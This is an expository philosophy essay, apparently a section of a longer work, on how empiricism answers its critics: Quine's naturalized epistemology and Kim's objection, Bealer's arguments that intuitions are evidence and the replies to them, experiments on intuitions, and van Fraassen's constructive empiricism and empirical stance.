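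### What Russell could say in reply

Quine does not supply the principle of inference that Russell said was missing. In *Epistemology Naturalized*, Quine (1969) says that philosophers are no further along than Hume was in justifying general claims about nature, and that "The Humean predicament is the human predicament." He proposes that they stop trying to justify science from outside and instead study, as psychologists would, how people get from the stimulation of their senses to a theory of the world. This approach, called naturalized epistemology, uses science to study science, which would be circular if the aim were to prove that science is reliable. Quine thinks there is little reason to worry about this once nobody hopes to deduce science from observations, but whether the circularity is harmless is disputed.

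Quine has shown that E is no worse off than other broad scientific claims, so anyone who rejects it merely for being a generalisation would have to reject chemistry too. Russell could agree but reply that chemists also rely on postulates that experience cannot supply, so if they know any chemistry, they have knowledge that does not come from experience alone, and E is false.

Russell came close to Quine's approach. *Russell's Naturalistic Turn* (Garvin 1991) describes a three-page plan from February 1943 in which Russell proposed to treat scientific method as valid and work out which inferences it allows, because he thought trying to justify it as a whole was futile. He remarked that even Hume would rather eat bread than a stone. But in the introduction to the *Inquiry*, Russell had also distinguished two theories of knowledge. In one, philosophers accept science as the best available account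 of the world and ask what sort of natural phenomenon knowing is. In the other, they arrange their beliefs in order, starting with those that seem credible without argument, and ask what they may infer from them. Russell thought the second went deeper, partly because a psychologist who studies the mistakes of animals can make mistakes too. According to Garvin, he never gave up this second inquiry.

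The disagreement is largely about whether the second inquiry is worth pursuing. In that inquiry, an empiricist cannot use physiology to support E, because physiology itself needs support. Quine thinks such an inquiry has no firmer starting point than science, so he sees no reason to avoid using physiology.

A rationalist can instead reply that Quine has changed the subject. His finding is about how information gets into a human body, and she can accept it. She can agree that she learned about colours through her eyes and still hold that, once she understands "red" and "green", reflection alone justifies her belief that nothing is both colours all over. To rule this out, Quine needs a claim about reasons, such as the one in his 1969 essay that whatever evidence there is for science is sensory evidence. He called that claim "unassailable", but physiology does not establish it. Holism gives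 him some support, since he can say that people would drop her belief about red and green if their theories worked better without it. But she can answer that they would still need reasons to think one theory better than another, and George Bealer argues that Quine's followers rely on intuitions at this point.

### Kim's objection

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim made a more general complaint in a 1988 paper, "What Is 'Naturalized Epistemology'?" Traditional theorists of knowledge ask what makes a belief justified, whereas Quine proposed to study how sensory stimulation leads people to their theories. Kim argued that this is a different subject, not a better way to study the old one. A purely descriptive theory leaves out justification, and therefore knowledge too, since a lucky guess can be true without being knowledge.

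One farmer might expect rain because her barometer has fallen, and another because he dreamed of a flood. A psychologist might explain the causes of both beliefs equally well without showing that the first farmer has a good reason and the second does not. In Kim's view, even "evidence" is a term of assessment, because to call something evidence for a belief is to say that it makes the belief more reasonable. He also thought that Quine had given up too soon. Philosophers had failed to deduce science from observations or to translate it into statements about observations, but they could still look for standards of justification that demand less than proof.

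In *Pursuit of Truth*, Quine replies to this kind of complaint, though he does not mention Kim there. He says that the theory of knowledge keeps its norms, which become "a chapter of engineering", the technology of predicting what we will observe. Engineers use physics to tell builders which beam will carry a load. Similarly, the finding that information comes only through the senses gives people reason to distrust telepaths and soothsayers, and they can use statistics to estimate how large an error to expect. Quine and his co-author Ullian had also listed virtues to look for in a hypothesis, including simplicity and refutability. By these standards the second farmer has gone wrong, because dreams are a poor guide to the weather.

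This answers the charge that Quine can only describe beliefs and never criticise them, but it does not fully restore the notion of justification that Kim wanted. Like engineers' advice, Quine's norms are addressed to people with a particular goal, in this case predicting what they will observe. Both farmers have that goal. The rationalist does not hold her belief about red and green in order to predict anything, and a theologian who had turned down Carnap's proposal could turn down Quine's advice on the same grounds.

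Kim's question also applies to the farmer with the barometer. Quine can tell her that barometers have predicted rain well in the past. If she asks why that gives her a reason to expect rain tomorrow, he can point to the success of relying on past records, or explain why pressure falls before a storm. Each answer uses more science, and Quine thinks no other kind is available. Kim and Russell both thought one could still ask what makes these answers good reasons.

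## Whether intuitions count as evidence: Bealer's three arguments and the replies

George Bealer answers the question that Kim and Russell left open by arguing that we recognise good reasons partly by intuition, and that empiricists do so too, although their theory forbids it. In his half of a 1992 symposium with Strawson, he gives three arguments that empiricism is incoherent, designed to persuade empiricists.

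### Bealer's target

Bealer attacks a package of three principles that he attributes to Quine and Quine's followers:

- Empiricism: a person's experiences or observations are that person's prima facie evidence.
- Holism: a person is justified in accepting a theory exactly when it is the simplest overall explanation of most or all of that evidence, or part of that explanation.
- Naturalism: the natural sciences, with the logic and mathematics they need, are that simplest theory.

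Together, the principles of empiricism, holism and naturalism imply that people are justified in believing natural science and nothing else. Bealer finds holism and naturalism very plausible and wants to show that the principle of empiricism is the mistake. He thinks many philosophers have held some version of it, including John Stuart Mill, William James and Hilary Putnam. He is unsure whether to add Hume and the logical positivists, because they seem to give special standing to relations of ideas or analytic truths.

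Bealer contrasts this package with the way people ordinarily support their beliefs, which he calls the standard justificatory procedure. Suppose a man drives past a pasture full of what look like sheep. They are white poodles, but one real sheep happens to be hidden among them. The man's belief that there is a sheep in the pasture is true, and he has a good reason for it, yet he does not know it. Philosophers use stories like this, called Gettier cases after Edmund Gettier, against the traditional definition of knowledge as justified true belief. Bealer says our evidence against the definition is our intuition that such a thing could happen and that the driver would not know there is a sheep.

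Bealer accepts that intuition can be criticized. In ordinary practice we can challenge any source of evidence, including memory and eyesight, and stop using it if it does badly enough. An empiricist might therefore still show that we should stop using intuition.

### What Bealer means by an intuition

For Bealer, an intuition is a conscious episode in which something seems true to the intellect. One of de Morgan's laws is that if P or Q is true, then P and Q are not both false. A student who meets this law for the first time may be unable to tell whether it is true, and then, a moment later, "just see" that it has to be. Nothing she sees or hears at that moment causes the change.

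We expect a house to fall if someone digs away its foundations, but it does not seem to us that it must fall, because we can conceive of it staying where it is or even rising. Bealer calls this a physical intuition. He defends only a priori intuitions, which present their content as necessary. He also distinguishes intuitions from things we remember. Most people believe that 5³ is 125 because a teacher told them or because they calculated it, not because it simply strikes them as true. Hunches differ from intuitions too, because they disappear when we learn that they are wrong. If you have a hunch that a coin is in my left hand, you lose it when I show you the coin in my right.

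An intuition can survive this kind of correction. According to the naive comprehension axiom of set theory, for every condition there is a set of exactly the things that meet it. Russell showed that the axiom leads to a contradiction, because the set of all sets that are not members of themselves would be a member of itself if and only if it were not. Bealer does not believe the axiom, but it still seems true to him. He compares it to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines with differently drawn arrowheads still look unequal to someone who has measured them.

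### Deciding what counts as an observation

Bealer calls the classifications that empiricists make by intuition "starting points", such as what counts as an observation, an explanation, a simple theory or a contradiction. If empiricists reply that intuition only guides them and is never evidence for their theory, he asks whether our intuitions about starting points are reliable.

If these intuitions are unreliable, Bealer argues, their errors will spread to everything the empiricist builds on them. People can often correct a local fault. For example, a man whose astigmatism distorts shapes can discover this from touch and from the things his eyes get right, such as colours. But someone who is wrong about what counts as an observation, or about which statements contradict each other, has nothing left to correct the errors with.

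If the intuitions the empiricist starts from are reliable, Bealer says, then whatever makes them reliable should also make our intuitions about evidence reliable. He claims that when we consider particular cases, we often have the intuition that intuitions are evidence. It follows that intuitions are evidence and that the principle of empiricism is false. Either way, the empiricist ends up with an unreliable theory that her own principles tell her to accept. Bealer adds that calling her starting points "judgments" instead of intuitions doesn't help her, because he can also ask whether the judgments are reliable.

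Casullo, in *Intuition, Thought Experiments, and the A Priori*, objects to the claim that we have intuitions that intuitions are evidence. Philosophers may treat intuitions as evidence without having an intuition that this is right, and many empiricists report that intuition strikes them as mysterious. Casullo also points out that different kinds of intuition may come from different mental processes, and that we cannot tell by introspection whether they do. This weakens the step from reliable judgments about observation to reliable judgments about evidence, because the process behind the first may be reliable when the process behind the second is not.

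Casullo's main objection is that Bealer has not shown that these intuitions are a priori. When we consider the driver, it seems to us that he does not know. Bealer's own definition requires that this also seem necessary, but his description of the case does not establish that it does. Even if it does, we can infer little from that about where the intuition came from. It seems to many people that every event must have a cause, perhaps because they have found causes all their lives. If classifying cases is a skill people learn from experience, empiricists can use it without breaking their own rule.

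Kornblith (2002), in *Knowledge and Its Place in Nature*, develops a view of this kind. He agrees with Bealer that philosophers of all schools use intuitions as evidence, but compares these philosophers to a rock collector who gathers samples of an interesting stone to find out what the samples have in common. The collector can tell at a glance that some rocks belong in the collection before he understands why, and he can even judge rocks he only imagines. These judgments are not a priori, since they draw on what he has learned, for example that hardness matters in classifying rocks and size perhaps does not. Kornblith thinks we recognise cases of knowledge in the same way, and that we agree about them because we share background beliefs that influence us without our noticing.

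On this account, intuitions matter most at the beginning of an inquiry and matter less as theories improve. It also holds that training improves judgment, so a trained geologist's is better than a beginner's. Descartes thought that knowledge required certainty, and few people now find that intuitive. Kornblith attributes the change to the success of sciences that never achieved certainty. Frank Jackson argues that people who abandon the central features of a concept have changed the subject. Kornblith replies that we can keep talking about gold while changing our minds about its central features, because the word "gold" refers to the metal, not our idea of it.

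Casullo thinks Kornblith's case against a priori intuition is inconclusive. Revising an intuition does not show that it came from experience, because reasoning can also lead people to revise one. The logician Gottlob Frege, for example, gave up the naive comprehension axiom because of Russell's paradox. Kornblith also needs evidence that background beliefs influence our intuitions and that those beliefs are empirical.

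But Kornblith can answer a charge of incoherence without proving his account. As long as it may be true, Bealer has not shown that empiricists who consult their intuitions contradict themselves. The account works better for "knowledge" than for logic, though. A collector has rocks to examine, but it is hard to think what samples would teach anyone de Morgan's law, which holds in every situation we can describe. In *Philosophers in Workaday Form*, a report on the conference where Bealer spoke, Thomas (1992) writes that the chairman, Professor Holdcroft, suggested that an empiricist could accept such intuitions as analytic truths. That suits logic better, but followers of Quine cannot accept it, because he rejected the notion of analytic truth.

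### Whether leaving out intuition is arbitrary

Bealer compares empiricists to imaginary "visualists", who accept what they see as evidence and reject everything they hear, touch or smell. Nobody would think the visualists were justified. Bealer asks how empiricists are any better, since ordinary practice treats intuition as evidence, just as it does touch.

An empiricist might answer that her method leads to a comprehensive theory that implies the method is justified. But people can easily construct a theory that implies its own justification. *A Rationalist Account of Intuitions (Pt. 1)* (2007), a Harvard seminar handout, gives the example of Bob, a theory on which sight is the only source of evidence and Bob is justified. Bealer concludes that the empiricist has to start from ordinary practice and show that intuition fails by ordinary standards.

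Tea-leaf reading fails three tests. One reader's predictions conflict with each other (consistency), different readers disagree (corroboration), and events do not bear the predictions out (confirmation). Bealer argues that intuition passes these tests about as well as observation does. Conflicts occur in both, and we usually resolve them by describing the case more carefully. For instance, there seem to be fewer odd numbers than whole numbers, because the whole numbers also include the even ones. But we can pair the odd numbers with the whole numbers, 1 with 1, 3 with 2, 5 with 3 and so on without end, which suggests that there are not fewer. The two intuitions are compatible once we distinguish two senses of "fewer". Similarly, a spectator who reports that Smith hit the bull's-eye, and then finds that the gun was a toy wired to the target's bell, revises his description of what he saw but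 still trusts his eyes.

Some conflicts may have no such solution, as with the naive comprehension axiom. Bealer replies that observation has such conflicts too. If you warm one hand, cool the other and put both in the same water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second.

Bealer considers another way to discredit a source of evidence. We could build the best theory we can from all the other sources and check whether the suspect source is reliable according to that theory. He imagines a political authority whose pronouncements people accept as evidence. The authority is careful never to say anything that could be checked, so it passes the three tests, but nothing else we know suggests that it is reliable. We should therefore reject it. Bealer thinks it would be preposterous for a visualist to use the same method against touch. He says the difference is that the authority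 is intuitively less basic than our senses, whereas sight and touch are equally basic. Since intuition seems to him as basic as experience, he concludes that empiricists cannot use this method to reject it.

Bealer also argues that if the empiricist departs from ordinary practice for no good reason, we have grounds to doubt the theories she arrives at. She cannot remove that doubt by citing theories that rest on intuition, because she thinks they are unjustified, or by citing her own theories, because those are the ones in doubt.

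Casullo replies by imagining that the authority has devoted followers, to whom its pronouncements seem as basic as eyesight. Bealer's rule lets them keep the authority as a source of evidence and lets other people reject it. Bealer had dismissed the empiricist's appeal to her own theory because it led to this kind of stalemate. An empiricist to whom intuition does not seem basic can use Bealer's rule to reject intuition. Casullo also doubts that the rule describes what people do. Philosophers who disagree about whether testimony is a basic source of evidence argue about how it resembles perception or how children learn from their parents, rather than consulting an intuition that testimony is basic.

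This reply leaves empiricists and rationalists in the same position, but it gives an empiricist no reason to exclude intuition rather than touch. One possible reason is that several senses can independently check the same thing. Hunt, in *Intuitions Might Not Be Sui Generis*, uses the example of a skunk, which we can see, hear, touch and smell. Intuitions rarely conflict with observation, but Bealer himself says this is mainly because the two concern different subjects, so the lack of conflict does little to show that intuitions are reliable. Hunt compares checking intuitions against more intuitions to feeling the same ball over and over while blindfolded.

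Intuition does differ from the senses in this way, but that may not be enough to exclude it altogether. Nobody can see, hear or smell my headache either, yet most empiricists accept that I have evidence of it.

### Whether science has a word for "justified"

Bealer's last argument develops one by the philosopher George Myro. Quine's followers hold that the natural sciences, in their simplest formulation, need no statements about what is necessarily true, what a word means or how to define it. By the three principles, such statements are therefore unjustified. Bealer applies the same reasoning to the principles themselves:

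1. By the three principles, a statement is justified only if it belongs to the simplest formulation of natural science.
2. The principles contain the words "justified", "simplest", "theory", "explain" and "prima facie evidence".
3. Those words are not part of the basic vocabulary of that formulation.
4. Nobody can add them by defining them in scientific terms, because the formulation contains no definitions.
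5. So the principles do not belong to natural science, and by their own standard they are unjustified.

Quine did allow people to introduce new abbreviations by convention. Bealer thinks Quine was not entitled even to this, and that it would not help anyway, because "justified" is already in use and the empiricist needs to say what it means.

Bealer thinks the empiricist's best reply is that science contains counterparts of these words. Perhaps some complicated predicate about behaviour and physiology, which he labels J, applies to exactly the theories that we call justified. If scientists could derive counterparts of the three principles using J and similar predicates, empiricism would be part of science after all. But to show that J has anything to do with justification, the empiricist needs at least one statement connecting the two vocabularies, such as "to be justified is, by definition,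 to be J". Because that statement is a definition, it is not in the simplest formulation of science. Adding it does not help to explain any observation, so by empiricist standards it is a needless complication.

The connecting statement also has too many rivals. Bealer says we can use logicians' techniques for making sentences refer to themselves to construct alternative definitions, which imply that any claim we like is justified, however crazy. The empiricist has no observation that favours one definition over another.

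The argument depends heavily on Quine's views about meaning. An empiricist who thinks science can include facts about what words mean will reject step 4, and this is the Harvard handout's main worry. Casullo leaves the argument aside for a similar reason. He says most present-day empiricists think that whether the sciences need notions of meaning is a scientific question, which no philosophical argument can settle in advance. Kornblith treats knowledge as a natural phenomenon that scientists can study, which would give science at least one term of this kind.

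According to Thomas, P. F. Strawson, the Oxford philosopher who replied to Bealer at the symposium, accepted Bealer's main contentions but thought they refuted a "narrowly-conceived naturalism" rather than any historically recognisable form of empiricism. Strawson also observed that our prima facie evidence includes memory, testimony, and what we notice about our own and other people's behaviour. Bealer had said in a note that much of his case would apply to an empiricism that accepted memory and testimony.

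Strawson seems to be right about the third argument. When several assumptions together lead to an absurd result, at least one of them is false, but we can't tell which by logic alone. Bealer blames the principle of empiricism because he finds the other two more plausible. Someone could instead blame Quine's rejection of meaning, which Hume would never have accepted. Bealer anticipates part of this reply. He thinks that even if the empiricist's theory went beyond natural science, Quine's techniques would probably remove words like "justified" from it. But this is a prediction about a theory nobody has written, and it again assumes that the empiricist wants to use Quine's techniques.

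### Whether intuitions are a distinct state of mind

Bealer distinguishes intuitions from beliefs that merely come to us quickly, because intuitions persist even when we know they are false and because other people cannot easily talk us into them. He wrote in a later paper that cajoling, intimidation or brainwashing can get someone to believe almost anything for a while, but not to have an intuition of it. If intuitions were only quick beliefs, it would be hard to see why they would be a basic source of evidence comparable to eyesight.

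Hunt doubts that this separates intuitions from beliefs. Some intuitions do disappear. A convinced utilitarian may once have found it intuitively wrong to kill one person to save five but no longer have that intuition. Some beliefs, such as prejudices and smokers' optimism about smoking, persist against the evidence. Professors also coach students into having the right reaction to Gettier cases, which looks a little like cajoling.

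Bealer adds that we can have a hunch about almost anything, whereas a priori intuitions concern only a limited range of propositions. Hunt grants this but thinks it proves little. He coins the word "hannch" for a hunch about something necessary and a priori, and argues that hannches are still hunches even though their range is narrower.

An intuition may be false even if it persists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intuition quotes the moral philosopher Shelly Kagan's suggestion that some moral intuitions may be illusions that "do not lose their intuitive appeal even when theory tells us better". Bealer can accept this, since he says the naive comprehension axiom still seems true to him although he does not believe it.

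He therefore needs some other reason to think that intuitions are mostly right. He argues that nobody fully has a concept unless their intuitions about it are largely correct. He imagines a woman who starts using a new word, "multigon", for closed figures with five or more straight sides, and who has never considered whether it applies to triangles. If she fully grasps her own concept, she will find on reflection that triangles are multigons if the concept is of any closed straight-sided figure, and that they aren't if it is of such a figure with at least five sides.

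*A Rationalist Account of Intuitions (Pt. 2)* (2007), a handout from the same seminar, objects that the account vindicates our current intuitions only if we already fully grasp the concepts involved. If two people disagree about whether the driver knows that there is a sheep, each can say that the other has not fully grasped the concept of knowledge.

### Experiments on intuitions

Bealer's claim that people's intuitions largely agree can be tested. In an experiment published in 2001, Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich told American university students about Bob, whose friend Jill has driven a Buick for many years. Bob concludes that Jill drives an American car. He does not realise that her Buick has been stolen and that she has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. About three quarters of the 66 Western students answered that Bob only believes that Jill drives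 an American car, while 13 of the 23 East Asian students answered that he really knows it.

The order in which people read cases can also affect their judgments. One such case is Truetemp, a man whose brain has changed without his knowledge so that his beliefs about the temperature are always right. Stacey Swain, Joshua Alexander and Weinberg reported in 2008 that people were less willing to say he knows the temperature if they had just read a clear case of knowledge, and more willing if they had just read a clear case of ignorance.

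Hunt cites both experiments against Bealer, but the cultural finding has not held up. Hamid Seyedsayamdost repeated the 2001 study and did not find the difference. Edouard Machery, Stich and several colleagues then tested Gettier cases in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States, and in all four countries people tended not to call some cases of justified true belief knowledge. Since Stich co-wrote the original study, this is good evidence that the reaction is not limited to Western students, although it does not show that everyone shares it or that it is correct.

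In 2019 Joshua Knobe, another experimental philosopher, argued more generally that philosophical intuitions are surprisingly robust, citing 30 studies in which an unexpected pattern of intuitions in one demographic group also appeared in others. Stich and Machery replied that his picture of the research was badly misleading and that many demographic differences are real. Part of the disagreement may be over what to compare. Suppose that a change to a story makes people in two countries less willing to call something knowledge, but that people in one country are more willing to begin with. The pattern is the same in both, yet the majorities may disagree about a given story. The majorities matter more for Bealer's purposes, because he uses people's verdicts on particular cases as evidence.

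Bealer could object to all of these experiments. In 1992 he complained that psychologists had never tested for intuitions in his sense, and that philosophers used the word for any unreflective belief. A student who ticks "really knows" on a questionnaire may be guessing or may have misread the story. Adam Feltz answers this kind of defence in *Problems with the appeal to intuition in epistemology* (2008). He argues that Bealer either fails to show that actual human beings can use intuitions as he recommends, or assumes what he needs to prove. If ordinary people's reactions do not count as intuitions, Bealer needs evidence that philosophers' reactions do. In *The Proper Role of Intuitions in Epistemology*, Feltz and Bishop therefore ask whether we should trust intuitions about knowledge when we want a correct theory of it.

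Some philosophers avoid the experiments by denying that intuitions were ever the evidence. In the online discussion *The debate over intuitions is one of the hottest in philosophy today*, one contributor explains that the evidence in a thought experiment is the proposition itself, for example that the driver does not know, rather than the psychological fact that it seems true to someone. Surveys of how things seem to people would then be irrelevant. But the contributor admits that this method is not neutral, since only people who judge the case correctly gain evidence from it. When judgments conflict, we still have to find out who is right.

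Most of the experiments also concern knowledge, morality and reference, where Bealer's case is weakest. He puts more trust in elementary logic and arithmetic, and says that if moral intuitions conflicted widely, only moral intuitions would lose their standing as evidence. Even if the Truetemp experiment shows that we should be careful about odd cases of knowledge, that is not yet a reason to doubt de Morgan's law.

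### Moderate rationalism

Bealer's moderate rationalism counts both experiences and intuitions as evidence and keeps the principle of holism, so a theory is justified if it belongs to the simplest overall theory that explains all or most of both. Natural science alone cannot be that overall theory because it does not explain our intuitions about higher mathematics, necessity or evidence. Mathematicians and philosophers have to contribute as well.

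The claim that intuitions are evidence can then meet its own standard if it helps to explain our intuitions about what counts as a good reason. Critics will object that this relies on intuitions to show that intuitions are evidence. Bealer can reply that the principle at least does not rule itself out, which is enough to leave him better off than the empiricist he describes.

Moderate rationalism is weaker than the view of many earlier rationalists. It allows that intuitions can be wrong, and Bealer gives more weight to intuitions about particular cases, such as the driver and the poodles, than to general ones. Casullo wonders what this implies for "nothing is red and green all over". Many rationalists say we simply see that it is true. If Bealer thinks we infer it from our intuitions about particular objects, then our grounds for it are a kind of generalisation. Rationalists have often complained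 that empiricists could offer only generalisation as grounds for logic and mathematics.

Bealer (1996) makes a stronger claim, that when science and philosophy try to answer the same central philosophical questions, philosophy can in most cases have the greater authority in principle. Someone can accept that intuitions are evidence without accepting this, and Casullo thinks rationalists would do better to draw on science. He suggests looking for empirical evidence that experience plays no relevant part in producing intuitions, that intuitions are reliable, and that their reliability can be explained. An empiricist would have to take such findings seriously by her own standards.

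Moderate rationalists can let observation correct their intuitions. Most people find it obvious that if two events happen at the same time for one observer, they happen at the same time for everyone, and according to the theory of relativity this is false. Bealer regards that example as still open to dispute, but he does not think such conflicts discredit intuition in general. Similarly, astronomers kept relying on their eyes after they found out that the Sun is larger than the Moon, even though the two look about the same size.

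## Empiricism as an attitude instead of a belief: van Fraassen

Russell and Bealer both attack a principle that they take empiricists to believe. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen has proposed two forms of empiricism that do without such a principle. The first, from 1980, is a view about the aim of science. The second, from 2002, is a way of approaching questions, which a person can adopt or reject but, strictly speaking, cannot believe.

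### Constructive empiricism

Van Fraassen proposed constructive empiricism in *The Scientific Image* (1980) as an alternative to scientific realism. Realists say that science aims at a true account of the world, including the parts nobody can see, and that accepting a theory means believing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*, the constructive empiricist holds that science aims at truth only about what is observable. On this view, accepting a theory involves believing only that it is "empirically adequate", meaning that what it says about observable things is true. A chemist who agrees can use atomic theory to design experiments while remaining undecided about whether atoms exist.

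By "observable" van Fraassen means what human beings could perceive with their unaided senses if they were in the right place. Jupiter's moons are observable, although we need a telescope to see them from Earth, because an astronaut could see them from close by. Electrons are not, since there is nowhere to stand from which anyone could see one. A charged particle does leave a visible trail of droplets in a cloud chamber, much as a jet leaves a trail across the sky. But we can look ahead of the jet's trail and see the jet, and we can never do this with the particle. (Norton, who counts the records of instruments as experience, objects in *Constructive empiricism* that this line depends too much on human eyes, and that van Fraassen gives no guide to which theories deserve acceptance.)

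Constructive empiricists read "electrons have negative charge" literally, as a claim about electrons that may well be true, so they do not need a theory of meaning like Ayer's. They say only that scientists can do their job without deciding whether the claim is true.

The arguments that defeat strong empiricism don't work against constructive empiricism either, because it is a claim about what science aims at. Van Fraassen compares this aim to the aim of a game. The aim of chess is checkmate, even if a particular player plays for money. Similarly, a physicist may believe in electrons and hope to discover the truth about them, and van Fraassen would say only that she believes more than science requires. Constructive empiricism doesn't imply that experience is the only source of knowledge, so it would not undermine itself if it were known some other way.

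A realist can still ask why science should stop at the observable. Van Fraassen once answered with the statement "Experience is our one and only source of information", which he recalls in *Reply to Chakravartty, Jauernig, and McMullin* (2004) as his former characterisation of empiricism. Russell's objection applies to this statement if it is the reason for adopting constructive empiricism. By 2004 van Fraassen thought that no statement could fill this role.

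### The argument of *The Empirical Stance*

Van Fraassen's main target in *The Empirical Stance* (2002) is what he calls naive empiricism, the view that to be an empiricist is to believe a certain statement. He labels the statement E+ and says that its exact wording does not matter. It could be "Experience is the only source of information about the world". It could also be something milder, such as the rough version in Baumann (2011), *Empiricism, Stances and the Problem of Voluntarism*, which says that we could not know what we know about the world without relying on the senses.

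He also thinks empiricists have always opposed a particular kind of metaphysics. Metaphysicians ask, for example, what explains the fact that many different things are red. Some answer that all red objects share in a further thing, the universal redness. Empiricists reply that we already understood that the objects were red, and that this universal is more obscure than what it was supposed to explain. They object both to the demand for an explanation and to the habit of answering it by postulating something.

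Bozzo's reconstruction of the argument against naive empiricism has more steps, but it comes to this:

1. To be an empiricist is to believe E+.
2. E+ is a factual claim, because it is not a tautology.
3. Empiricists take science as their model, and in science people may disagree with any admissible factual claim. As van Fraassen puts it, "In science disagreement is not impiety, and doubt is not treason".
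4. E+ is admissible by empiricist standards. Empiricists criticise a claim by showing that it conflicts with E+, and E+ does not conflict with itself.
5. So claims contrary to E+ are admissible.
6. But empiricists rule out a claim by showing that it conflicts with E+, so claims contrary to E+ are inadmissible.

Step 5 requires an empiricist to admit as a rival the rationalist claim that people can discover some facts about the world by reason alone, but step 6 requires her to exclude it. Van Fraassen concludes that step 1 is false. If empiricists tolerate disagreement with E+, they lose their case against metaphysics, and if they do not, the case "bites its own tail".

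Russell objected that nobody could know E+. Van Fraassen's argument would work even if somebody could, because empiricists want both to welcome disagreement and to use E+ to rule views out, and these aims conflict. Van Fraassen also accepts a second objection, closer to Russell's, that E+ goes beyond anything experience could support and is therefore itself metaphysics. Chakravartty (2004), in *Stance relativism*, thinks this second objection is the better reason for not defining empiricism by a factual claim.

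### Whether "admissible" means the same thing throughout

The philosopher Anja Jauernig objected in 2007 that the word "admissible" changes its meaning between steps 5 and 6. In step 5 it means that people may put a claim forward and argue for it, but in step 6 it means that the claim is compatible with E+. A claim can be both open to discussion and incompatible with E+, just as someone who believes that the Earth is round can let a flat-earther speak.

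Bozzo considers whether van Fraassen could close the gap by claiming that, for an empiricist, whatever conflicts with E+ is also closed to discussion. But Bozzo sees no reason why someone who merely believes E+ should agree to this. It would make sense for someone who already had a settled unwillingness to engage with metaphysics, which is the attitude van Fraassen uses to define empiricism in his alternative. Bozzo therefore thinks the argument assumes its conclusion.

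Bozzo illustrates the point with an example that van Fraassen took from the philosopher of science Wesley Salmon. Scientologists claim that painful memories persist in the mind as "engrams", which a trained counsellor can locate with an electrical meter and remove. Scientists should not refuse to consider this, because it is a factual claim and could turn out to be true. They can then judge it false, or probably false, because it conflicts with what they know. Bozzo thinks the empiricist can likewise treat "reason alone reveals facts about the world" as admissible but false.

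This removes the contradiction, but the comparison with Scientology makes the empiricist's position look stronger than it is. Scientists have evidence against engrams that does not depend on a general principle about knowledge. If the empiricist's only ground for calling the rationalist's claim false is that it conflicts with E+, the rationalist can ask why the empiricist does not give up E+ instead. She then needs support for E+, which Russell said she could not have. Bozzo allows that naive empiricism may fail for this more traditional reason.

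Jauernig also doubted whether E+ could rule out metaphysics. "People have substantial a priori knowledge of the world" conflicts with E+, but "Universals exist" does not seem to, because E+ is about how we get information, and universals might exist even if we had no information about them. Jauernig proposed that empiricists should admit all and only those hypotheses that could be investigated empirically or that follow from E+. This rule excludes the hypothesis that universals exist and admits E+, but it admits E+ by mentioning it specifically, which invites Kordig's complaint about arbitrary privilege.

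Van Fraassen answered that anyone who adds a commitment of this kind is no longer a naive empiricist, because her position now involves more than believing a statement. He is right, but his answer weakens his argument. Tolerating disagreement, as step 3 requires, is also a commitment. A person who simply believes E+ has not made that commitment, so she does not contradict herself. Van Fraassen has shown that believing a single statement does not commit someone to everything he expects of an empiricist, but he has not shown that the belief is absurd.

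Teller (2004), in *What Is a Stance?*, also thinks the argument supports only a weaker conclusion. If E+ is a factual claim that experience cannot support, then nobody can show that reason requires us to believe it. A person might still believe it, without claiming that those who disagree are reasoning badly, as a gambler may believe fervently that his number is about to come up. Teller admits that few people may want this option. Like saying that E+ is true but unknown, it gives a rationalist no reason to accept E+.

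### What a stance is

Van Fraassen proposes that empiricism, like other philosophical positions, can be a stance. Kusch, in *Stances, Voluntarism, Relativism*, describes a stance as a bundle of values, emotions, policies, preferences and beliefs. The beliefs do not define it. Bozzo gives the example of a pacifist, who may well believe that war is always wrong and needs some beliefs about what counts as violence. But someone who shared all her beliefs without wanting violence to end would not be a pacifist.

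As Chakravartty summarises it, the empiricist's stance has three policies: refusing demands to explain what we observe by things underlying it, refusing answers that postulate such things, and following the methods of the sciences. These policies cannot refute themselves, but the first two are in tension with the third, because scientists constantly explain what they see by postulating what they cannot see. Lockyer and others, for example, postulated an unknown element to explain a line in the spectrum of sunlight. Chakravartty suggests that van Fraassen means the first two policies to rule out only believing such explanations. An empiricist could then postulate electrons to help build a theory that gets the observable facts right, which is how constructive empiricists already describe scientific work.

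Van Fraassen has reasons for treating empiricism as a stance besides avoiding self-defeat. He thinks that no substantial thesis unites the people we call empiricists. Early empiricists attacked innate ideas, for example, while the logical positivists cared about organising scientific knowledge and had little interest in the psychology of ideas. He also argues that materialism, the view that everything is physical, makes more sense as a stance. If "physical" means what present-day physics describes, materialism will probably prove false when physics changes, and if it means whatever a future physics will describe, nobody yet knows what materialists are claiming. But materialists do not abandon their position whenever physicists revise their theories, which is understandable if they are committed to following physics as it changes.

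Teller compares a stance to a policy, which helps to show how a stance can be criticized. In his example, guide-dog trainers use only Labradors because they know that Labradors do well and are easy to get, and they lack the resources to assess every other dog. The policy rests partly on facts, so the trainers would have reason to change it if Labradors became rare or sickly. They might also override it for an exceptional poodle. An empiricist who thinks of her position this way can accept an occasional exception without giving it up, whereas one counterexample would refute the claim "Only experience is a source of information".

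### What an empiricist can say to a metaphysician

Changing empiricism from a thesis to a stance raises the question of why anyone should adopt it. The natural reason for refusing to postulate universals is that experience cannot support them, but that looks very much like E+. Steup (2011), in *Empiricism, metaphysics, and voluntarism*, objects that rejecting metaphysics seems to presuppose the doctrine the stance was meant to replace.

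Van Fraassen gives a different reason, that metaphysics is "not worth it". He compares it to a game that nobody can lose. The philosopher Nelson Goodman, for example, argued that there are no sets, on the premise that different things must have different ultimate parts. (The set containing only Socrates is supposed to differ from Socrates, yet they seem to be made of the same parts.) Goodman's opponent can deny the premise, and no observation or experiment will settle who is right. If Goodman finds a contradiction in his opponent's theory, the opponent can repair the theory. Van Fraassen concludes that empiricists should stop trying to refute metaphysical statements and decline to do metaphysics.

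This partly answers Steup. We can learn from experience that metaphysical disputes go on for centuries without a result, so a person can cite this without assuming E+. But whether an endless dispute is a waste of time is a question about values, and Ayer thought we could learn from McTaggart's argument about time even if we rejected it.

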